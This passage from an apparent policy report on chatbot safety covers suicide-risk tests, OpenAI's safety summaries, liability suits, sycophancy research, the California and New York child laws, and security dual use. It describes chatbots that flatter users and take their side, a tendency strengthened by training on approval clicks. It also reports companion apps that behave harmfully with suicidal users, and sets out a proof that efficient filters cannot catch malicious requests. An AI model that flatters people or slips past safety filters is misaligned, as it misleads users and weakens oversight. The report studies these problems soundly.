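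The companion apps behaved badly in 77% to 93% of conversations, depending on the app and the character. Grok 4.3 did so in 83% of conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36%, GPT-5.5 in 17% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10%. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations and still behaved badly in most of them. The companion apps often listened without judgement but seldom referred anyone to crisis help.

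GPT-5.5 did better when users had moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. The share of its conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23% to 10%. This fits the Oxford result, since a plan is much easier to recognise than remarks about sleep. For Grok, the share rose from 65% to 100%.

The Oxford study used an Anthropic model to grade the replies and found Anthropic's models best, so the grader may have favored its own company's models. But Liao and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the grader, and Claude Sonnet 5 still came out ahead of GPT-5.5. One of the Oxford researchers also graded 80 replies by hand, and those grades closely matched the automated ones. All four experiments used simulated users, so they can't show how many real people a better reply would have helped.

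### Safety summaries

OpenAI's main remedy is to give ChatGPT notes about warning signs from earlier conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a model trained for the purpose writes these short, factual notes, which the company calls safety summaries. If a user mentions wanting to die on Monday and on Thursday asks an ambiguous question that might look harmless on its own, ChatGPT can use Monday's note to interpret it.

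OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise its answers. OpenAI also trained the model to connect warning signs within a single long conversation.

The company reported these gains in May 2026:

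| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the gains are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement in the rate of safe replies could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which would leave one dangerous case in ten without a safe reply, or a rise from 6% to 9%, which would leave more than nine in ten without one.

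The figures imply that the earlier model failed at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm in this test. If safe replies rose by half, the old rate was at most 67%, because a 50% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the old rate was at most 50%.

Seven months earlier, in October, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. Both claims can be true because the October test covered users who asked for self-harm instructions, while the May test measured whether the model used earlier warning signs to interpret a later request. The 95% figure did not mean that OpenAI had fixed its long-conversation problem.

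Safety summaries probably wouldn't help most users like the one in the Oxford study, since poor sleep and a missed meal aren't acute danger. The researchers used GPT-5.5 through a developer interface, so they didn't test the summaries. They propose a similar approach, in which the model keeps a running note of anything the user mentions about their wellbeing and rereads it before each reply. That would cover milder distress, but the company would have to keep notes on far more people.

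### What a screen finds when the danger is rare

OpenAI estimates that in any week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a company screens a million users with software that misses 5% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These error rates are invented, but they would be good for such a hard task.

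| | Shows signs of planning | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The screen flags 95% of the 1,500 people it is meant to detect, but only one flag in eight is correct because it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 people. To make even half the flags correct without missing more people, the company would have to cut the error rate among those other people from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 700. OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations makes the same point with a rare disease, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

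ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that scale, the same screen would raise about 10 million flags a week, 9 million of them false, and still miss 67,500 people. Spending five minutes on each flag would require more than 21,000 full-time human reviewers.

If a second check on the flagged users also missed 5% of the real cases and wrongly kept 5% of the others, it would leave 1,354 correct flags and 499 false ones per million users, so nearly three in four flags would be correct. The number of people missed would rise from 75 to 146. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify the same ambiguous messages, the second would add little. A human can get new information by asking the user a question, which is a better reason to involve one than any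 special skill at reading transcripts.

Whether one correct flag in eight is good enough depends on how the company responds to a flag. By the threshold rule for classifiers, acting on every flag makes sense if missing a person in danger is more than seven times as bad as troubling someone who is fine. That is easy to accept if the response is a gentle question or a helpline number, but much harder if it is a police visit, which can be frightening or dangerous.

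The example also omits users who only hint at distress, because OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers only those with explicit signs. Lowering the threshold to catch the others would cause many more false alarms, since hints such as sleeping badly are common in any population.

### The cost of watching more closely

Reading more of what users write would help a company spot distress, but it would also give the company a more intimate record of their lives. A note that somebody considered suicide could seriously harm that person if it leaked or if a lawyer obtained it for a divorce case. OpenAI promises to keep the summaries for only a limited time but doesn't say how long. Its evaluators rated their factual accuracy 4.34 out of 5 on average, so some contain mistakes. Because of such a mistake, a user who was quoting a novel might find ChatGPT unusually cautious for a while and never learn why.

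More warnings would also annoy people and might teach them to ignore warnings. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries. That finding is reassuring, but it covers acute cases, and the risk is greater for milder signs. Peart and colleagues want future tests to include users who mention one late night and nothing else, to check that a more attentive model doesn't interrupt everybody.

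The most serious drawback of having chatbots alert somebody is that people might stop confiding in them. In one experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, people who believed a virtual interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of opening up than those who thought a person was involved. A chatbot that might alert somebody could lose that advantage. In a UK survey for the charity Mental Health UK, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures are self-reported, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

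A company could reduce these drawbacks by letting users choose whether to be monitored. Peart and colleagues suggest an optional mode that checks for signs of distress across conversations, which users could turn on after being told what it stores. This would suit somebody who knows that their depression comes back every winter, but it wouldn't reach a teenager who is hiding a suicide plan. The people in most danger may be the least likely to turn it on.

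### Bringing in a person

When somebody expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain, where a trained person can ask direct questions, stay on the line and, in an emergency, send help. A 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers' intent to die fell during calls to American crisis lines. The study had no comparison group, since nobody could ethically turn callers away, so some of the improvement might have happened without the call.

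When a chatbot displays a crisis line's number, the user still has to call it. A test of the chatbot's replies counts displaying the number as a full success, even if the user never calls. In August 2025, OpenAI was planning to add one-click access to emergency services and exploring ways to connect people with licensed therapists before a crisis. Companies could measure whether such features work by counting how many users reach a human, which would be more informative than counting referrals.

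OpenAI has also added features that can alert somebody the user knows. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about signs of acute distress. Adults can name a trusted contact, although OpenAI says this doesn't replace crisis services. Alerting a friend is less drastic than alerting the police. But a parent or partner is sometimes the cause of the distress, as in the Oxford study's domestic abuse scenarios, so it matters that adults can choose the contact.

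The company treats danger to others differently from self-harm. In August 2025 it said that a small team reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and might tell the police about an imminent threat. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This was a reasonable distinction, given how many flags would be false.

Human judgement has limits too. An inquiry cited by Peart and colleagues looked at 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with British mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Most people whom staff put in that group do not die by suicide, and the staff faced the same problem of predicting rare events as the screen. Services can still follow up with patients over weeks, which helps when a single assessment is this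 unreliable.

### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes?

The Raines' case is now one of many. In February 2026 a California judge grouped it with other suits to be handled together (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In October the plaintiffs' firm Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

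#### Protected speech

A chatbot company could argue that the First Amendment protects its chatbot's output as speech. American courts have usually refused to hold artists responsible for suicides. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents whose son had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. But the comparison with a record is rather weak, because Osbourne sang the same words to every listener, while a chatbot writes each reply for one person, sometimes after that person has described a plan to die.

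The leading chatbot case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. He had become closely attached to a character on Character.AI. ABC7 News reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* that in May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed, including claims against Google over its role in Character.AI's development. According to an article in the National Law Review, the judge ruled that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

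That left the question open, and those cases are unlikely to resolve it because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families. The argument continues in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

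#### Section 230 and product liability

Section 230, which protected Meta from some claims about its feeds, gives chatbot companies weaker protection because a chatbot composes its own replies instead of carrying other people's posts. Peart and colleagues report that no court had decided by October 2025 whether the law covers AI output. According to a second article in the National Law Review, the defence is very unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now aim their claims at design features, as they did against social media companies.

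The same article gives more weight to OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service" rather than a product. Strict product liability normally applies only to products, and it requires a family to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The article says that OpenAI would win if the court accepted its description. That seems overstated in the Raines' case, because they also claim negligence. They would lose their easiest claim, but could still win by proving that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

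Judges can also let a case proceed without settling the new legal questions about AI. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google go ahead over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she applied ordinary defamation law at this early stage and left those questions for later. For now, companies can't count on speech protection or Section 230 to end such cases early, but no family has established a general rule that companies must pay.

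#### What liability changes

Lawsuits give companies a financial reason to fix failures that previously cost them nothing. They can also force companies to disclose internal records, which outside tests of chatbot replies cannot do. But lawsuits are slow, and causation is hard to prove when a person had been ill for years before using the chatbot.

Liability may also push companies towards the wrong safeguards. A company worried about juries has good reason to show a helpline number after every explicit mention of suicide, because it can prove that it did so. It has less reason to improve its chatbot's replies to scattered remarks like those in the Oxford study, where even experts disagree about the right reply.

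OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Florida suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that keeps safety summaries will find that argument harder to make, because the summaries may show what it knew. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it not to keep any. Legislators could deal with this by requiring large chatbot companies to look for signs of serious danger, and by protecting those that look carefully and respond reasonably from liability for the cases they miss.

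## Attachment to chatbots: the California and New York laws on children

A 15-year-old quarrels with her best friend and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot answers that her anger makes sense and that she deserves to be heard. Most parents would be content with that reply, and it contains nothing a filter should block. But after a year of similar replies every evening, she may find the chatbot easier company than her friend and stop calling her, a harm that nobody could trace to a single reply.

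The possible harm from attachment is spread across the chatbot's replies, so a safeguard that checks them one at a time would pass them all. This differs from the case of users in distress, where the warning signs were spread across the user's messages.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people noticeably more. Users soon posted examples, including one in which ChatGPT praised somebody for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

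Developers train chatbots partly by scoring replies and rewarding the model for the ones that score well. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. In a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that users' approval can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with users or praising them more than they deserve. A click rates a single reply at the time, so it doesn't capture later effects. Someone who has just read that they were right about a quarrel may well press thumbs-up, and that rating won't reflect the end of the friendship three months later.

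OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was falsely reassuring because people's liking for the flattery was part of the problem.

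### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured sycophancy in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They calculated what share of the replies that took a side explicitly endorsed what the user had done.

The study began with 3,027 requests for general advice. Human advisers, who were newspaper columnists and popular Reddit commenters, endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was on average 47% higher. The gap is wide either way, but the paper's wording leaves open whether that means 47 percentage points, for a rate of 86%, or 47% of 39, for a rate of 57%.

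The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had voted that the author was in the wrong in every post, but the models cleared the author in 51% of them. The models also endorsed the user's action in 47% of a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as deceiving somebody.

The Reddit result slightly overstates the difference between chatbots and people. The researchers picked posts that humans had condemned, so a model could only err towards leniency. Strangers on Reddit also have no friendship to protect, and a friend might have sided with the post's author too.

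Cheng and colleagues note that flattery is hard to spot in a single reply, because personal questions have no agreed right answer. "You did what is right for you" may be good advice for one person and bad advice for another. The bias can be seen only by counting across thousands of replies.

The team also ran two experiments on how flattery affects people. In the first, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and a chatbot's verdict on it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, people who got the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the first experiment and one in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, by 1.45 points in the first and 0.49 in the second.

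The same people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval will therefore tend to make it more flattering, as OpenAI did. But both experiments measured what people intended right after one conversation, so they can't show whether any friendships ended as a result.

### What weeks of use do to people

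Two longer experiments come closer to the teenager's year of evening chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

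People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, saw other people less and depended on the chatbot more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was weak for loneliness, with a regression coefficient of 0.03 on a four-point scale, and somewhat stronger for emotional dependence, at 0.10 on a five-point scale. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so something else, such as a failing marriage, may have made some people both chat more and grow lonelier. Across all participants, loneliness and time with other people both fell very slightly over the four weeks. No group went without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain both changes.

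The random assignments give firmer evidence. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, so a design choice can increase use. People assigned personal topics became slightly less dependent than those free to choose their topics, though slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. Restricting a chatbot to homework may therefore do less to prevent attachment than one would expect.

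In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user's views, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same model with different instructions, and none remembered earlier conversations.

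| Flattering chatbot compared with neutral | Difference | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot for advice | 0.37 points smaller, on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 against 5.70, on a 7-point scale | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |

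The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread between individuals. At 0.2, a random person from the neutral chatbot group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect is small, and people did not withdraw from their friends, but it appeared in only three weeks. However, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical support could do damage, so ordinary use might have a weaker effect.

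In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and Ibrahim and colleagues expect that developers will have to change the models. Developers can do this in training if they measure flattery over many replies. Removing flattery wouldn't remove attachment, however, because people also felt increasingly understood by the neutral chatbot over the weeks.

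Both long experiments studied adults. The laws that followed are about children, who may be more easily attached, but these experiments can't confirm it.

### Adam's Law in California

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It requires chatbots that could pass for a person to disclose that they are AI, and companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. For users a company knew to be minors, it added a reminder to take a break every three hours and measures against sexual content. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. In a message quoted in a later California Legislature analysis, he objected to rules that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people.

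SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, is the compromise reached after that veto. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text.

The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. A company must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. Before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. If it tests only with public benchmarks, it must explain why.

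Several defaults apply to children, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A session ends after one hour, and the daily total is two hours across all of the company's companion chatbots.

The time limit resembles the one Meta accepted for teenagers, but it seems too loose to prevent dependence. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' study averaged 28 minutes a day, so a two-hour cap would have affected none of the 981 participants, including those who became most dependent. The memory default is easier to defend, because a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets can seem much more like a friend.

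The law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour with children. These include claiming to be human or to have feelings, simulating romantic interest, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattery "disproportionate to the context". So California regulates chatbot replies, although most of the law concerns the service around them.

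As the text reads, SB 243's extra protections for known minors lapse on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California would have neither the three-hour reminder nor the new limits.

### New York's list of twelve

New York already had a law on AI companions, which was in effect by November 2025, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new law on 28 October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reported that the Assembly passed it unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups.

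The New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists a dozen "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to under-18s. It calls them design features, but it defines most of them by what the chatbot writes. For example, the chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels emotions, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, present personal opinions, flatter, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The bill also bans sexual content and the encouragement of secrecy, self-harm or disordered eating. The attorney general can add features by regulation.

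| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July | 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbots covered | Able to sustain a relationship with the user | Nearly any AI that holds a conversation, with exceptions for narrow business uses |
| Age unknown | Determine it, or treat everyone as a child | No banned features until a check finds the user is an adult |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Banned |
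| Claims to be human | Reasonable measures against them | Banned |
| Memory | Off by default, except for safety and settings | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours ago |
| Time limits and notifications | Two hours a day, no push notifications | No rule |
| Risk assessment before release | Required | No rule |
| Independent audit | First due by 1 January 2029 | No rule |
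| Civil penalty | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Up to $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, and families for actual harm | The attorney general |

### What an engineer would have to build

Much of California's law calls for ordinary software, such as a timer, a notification switch and a link to a parent's account. These features don't depend on a language model's judgement, and an engineer can check that they work. The 14 behaviours are harder to control, but the law requires companies to take reasonable measures. A company that trained its model against flattery, tested it on thousands of conversations and fixed the problems it found would have a good defence if the model still produced a flattering reply.

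New York's law has no such allowance. An engineer would probably train a separate version of the model for minors and filter its replies. Ibrahim and colleagues built their neutral chatbot similarly, by having a model write each reply and then revise it to remove any praise or validation. Suppose teenagers in New York receive a million replies a day from one chatbot, 2% of the drafts contain flattery, and the filter catches 95% of those. A thousand flattering replies would still reach teenagers every day. If a court counted each one as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $25 million a day.

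No court is likely to go that far, but the risk gives a company good reason to set the filter's threshold very low. The filter may then block even a "well done" to a 13-year-old who has finally solved an equation.

The more important difference between the two memory rules is that California exempts information needed to keep the child safe, while New York's text has no such exception. OpenAI's safety summaries, which let ChatGPT interpret a question on Thursday in light of a suicidal remark on Monday, use the kind of information that New York forbids a chatbot to carry over. New York's ban on unprompted questions about emotions could also discourage a chatbot from asking about scattered hints of depression. The legislature presumably wanted to stop companies from exploiting what children confide. The attorney general could try to fix these problems with regulations, but an amendment would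 be safer.

### The other states, the suits against OpenAI and the British gap

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compared them just before Newsom signed Adam's Law. All 12 require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Most protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors, so a company can benefit from not finding out users' ages. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Georgia does so in some cases. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, which is close to the approach Newsom vetoed.

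Nine of these laws don't take effect until 2027, but attorneys general can already use general consumer-protection law. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under its own state's law. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses ChatGPT of feigning compassion while preying on vulnerable people. Arizona says the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

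OpenAI replied that it already has protections for teenagers and reminds users to take breaks. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information or getting things done, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure rebuts the accusation, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for chemistry may also confide in it at night, and a low average is compatible with a small group talking to it for hours. The share of teenagers who use it for more than an hour a day would be more informative.

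Britain has no equivalent of either state's law. Its Online Safety Act doesn't cover many private conversations with chatbots, the same gap that limited Ofcom's investigation of Grok. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with requests for abuse images, for example, but not with attachment, because flattering a lonely 14-year-old isn't illegal.

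### Objections to the laws

#### Vague terms

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, says that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Her question is fair because the ban on posing as a fictional human character could stop a chatbot from playing a waiter for a child who is practising French, and the ban on personal opinions could stop it from saying which of two essay titles it prefers.

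The attorney general can publish definitions and knows what the drafters meant, because the bill's sponsor developed it with that office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. Flattery can also be measured, as Cheng and colleagues show. A regulator could say that a chatbot may not endorse users' actions much more often than human advisers do. But that standard applies to thousands of replies taken together, while New York's law applies to each one. California's phrase "disproportionate to the context" is no more precise, but this matters less because the law requires only reasonable measures.

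#### Age checks

To identify which users are children, a company has to ask all users for information. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for all users. Ambrose proposes that parents switch on a "child flag" when they set up a device and that apps be required to respect it, so that adults would not have to hand over any more personal data.

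For apps, California's system is close to that proposal. The phone's operating system prompts the user for their age during account setup, then passes apps only an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. This is cheap and fairly private, but nobody has to verify the age, so a 14-year-old who set up her own phone with a false birthdate will get the adult chatbot. In a web browser, where the age bracket may be missing, companies need a stronger method. Eichen and Leong report that draft regulations would accept facial age estimation, identity documents or cryptographic proofs, but not an age the user merely states.

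Under New York's law, a company can take a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous. They must delete the data immediately after the check. These rules reduce the privacy risk but don't remove it, because a company can't prove to users that it has deleted a face scan. Adults who refuse the check can use only the children's version of the chatbot.

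#### Free speech

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued New York in November 2026 over the warning labels the state requires on social media. The group argues that the state can't force websites to carry the state's message (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). It also sued over the state's law on addictive feeds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). Neither suit concerns the chatbot law, but the same arguments could be used against it.

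A compelled-speech challenge to the notice that the user is talking to AI looks weak, because courts are more lenient about compulsory statements of plain fact. New York's bans on opinions and flattery are much more vulnerable, since they restrict what a chatbot may express. If chatbot output counts as speech, which is still unsettled, the state would have to justify the bans with strong evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed a correlation at best. New York could offer stronger evidence from randomised experiments, but those studied adults and found small effects. California's limits on time and notifications should be easier to defend because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

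#### Lost benefits

Many teenagers already use these products. A Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month (cited in Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). In a RAND study, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

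Neither law bans children from chatbots, and a child can still get help from one that doesn't pretend to be a friend. But companies may choose to exclude children. Under Adam's Law, a company that keeps minors out has to check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from nearly all the other requirements. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. That is probably a good result for an app built on simulated romance. It would be a real loss if the makers of general-purpose chatbots did the same, because that would spare children the flattery but also deny them help with homework.

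#### Exemptions

*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to get state rules to exempt some key products. Adam's Law keeps SB 243's exceptions for customer-service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The exception for customer-service bots is sensible, because people are unlikely to become attached to them. The exception for voice assistants is harder to justify now that a speaker in a child's bedroom can run the same kind of model as a companion app. A law based on what a chatbot can do, with no exceptions for particular devices, would avoid this problem.

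### What the audits could show

Most of California's duties begin in July 2027, but the first audits aren't due until 1 January 2029. After that, companies need an audit every two years and before releasing any change that, by their own assessment, will increase the risk to children.

An auditor can check whether the daily limit works, whether memory is off for a 14-year-old, and whether the company ran the tests it described. An auditor could also repeat Cheng and colleagues' count on the children's version. If that version cleared 20% of the posters whom Reddit users had condemned, instead of 51%, the company would have evidence that its training had worked.

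The law requires auditors to check whether the company set up suitable policies and followed them, so the audit would not show whether children had become less dependent or less lonely. A company could pass with all its timers working while its users grew more attached. Measuring the effect on children requires a comparison group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, like those in the three-week experiment, researchers need about 400 people in each group (16 ÷ 0.2²). A large company could easily run such a trial with parents' consent, but the law doesn't require one.

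Outsiders will also see little of what the auditors find. Companies need to publish only a high-level summary. The attorney general gets a longer one, but can demand the full report only for cause and must then keep it confidential. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. Trade groups had complained about the burden on start-ups, and the exemption spares those firms a large expense. But it probably also covers most specialised companion apps, which behaved far worse than the leading general-purpose chatbots in the tests with simulated suicidal users.

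## Finding and exploiting software flaws

A single flattering reply does almost no harm, but a single reply about a flaw in widely used software can help someone break into thousands of computers. The same reply can also help the software's maintainers fix the flaw.

Suppose someone pastes 200 lines of code into a chatbot and writes "find the flaw in this code". The chatbot answers that line 140 copies user input into memory without checking its length. That answer would let a programmer who maintains the code fix the flaw in ten minutes, but it would also show an attacker who copied the code from a public website where to start an attack.

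### One request from a defender and an attacker

Much security work is dual use in this way, including building exploits. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw to do something the computer's owner never allowed.

| Task | Why a defender does it | Why an attacker does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | To repair it | To have a way in |
| Build an exploit | To prove that the flaw is real and urgent | To break in |
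| Study a published repair | To check that it is complete | To learn what is wrong on computers that don't have it yet |

When a defender and an attacker send the same request, a filter that reads only the request has to treat them alike. Blocking the request may leave the defender's code broken, but allowing it gives the attacker the answer too.

The model could name the flaw and suggest a repair but decline to write the exploit. This is worth doing, because few people used to have the skill to build exploits. But an attacker can take the description to another model that will write the exploit, and the repair itself reveals the flaw.

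Under the threshold rule for classifiers, if one such request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, blocking them all makes sense only if helping an attacker is more than 999 times as bad as turning away a defender. A defender who is turned away may lose the chance to fix a hospital's software before somebody attacks it, so a false positive can also lead to a break-in. This is a more serious loss than the convenience customers lose when a company wrongly blocks their photo edits while trying to stop edits that undress people.

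### What Ball and colleagues proved about filters

Some filters would fail even if attackers never used the same words as defenders. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved this for two kinds of filter. A prompt filter reads the user's request and either passes it to the model or rejects it. An output filter reads the request and the model's answer, then releases or blocks the answer.

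Their main theorem is about prompt filters. For any source of innocent requests that can produce a great many different ones, there exist a model and a source of malicious requests such that the malicious requests draw harmful answers from the model, and the two sources are indistinguishable to any filter that runs much faster than the model. Such a filter rejects malicious requests about as often as innocent ones, with a negligible difference, ε. If it wrongly rejects 1% of innocent requests, it catches at most 1% + ε of the malicious ones.

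The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, and adding more computers doesn't help much. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver has to calculate 2^(2^*t*) modulo *N*, where *N* is the product of two large primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes apparently has to square a number *t* times in a row, while the puzzle's maker can use them to take a shortcut. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but cryptographers have looked for one for decades. The assumption matters because companies want filters to use much less computing than the model, which lets the model finish calculations that its filter has no time for.

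The theorem on output filters holds even when the filter has more computing time than the model. For any model, there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers.

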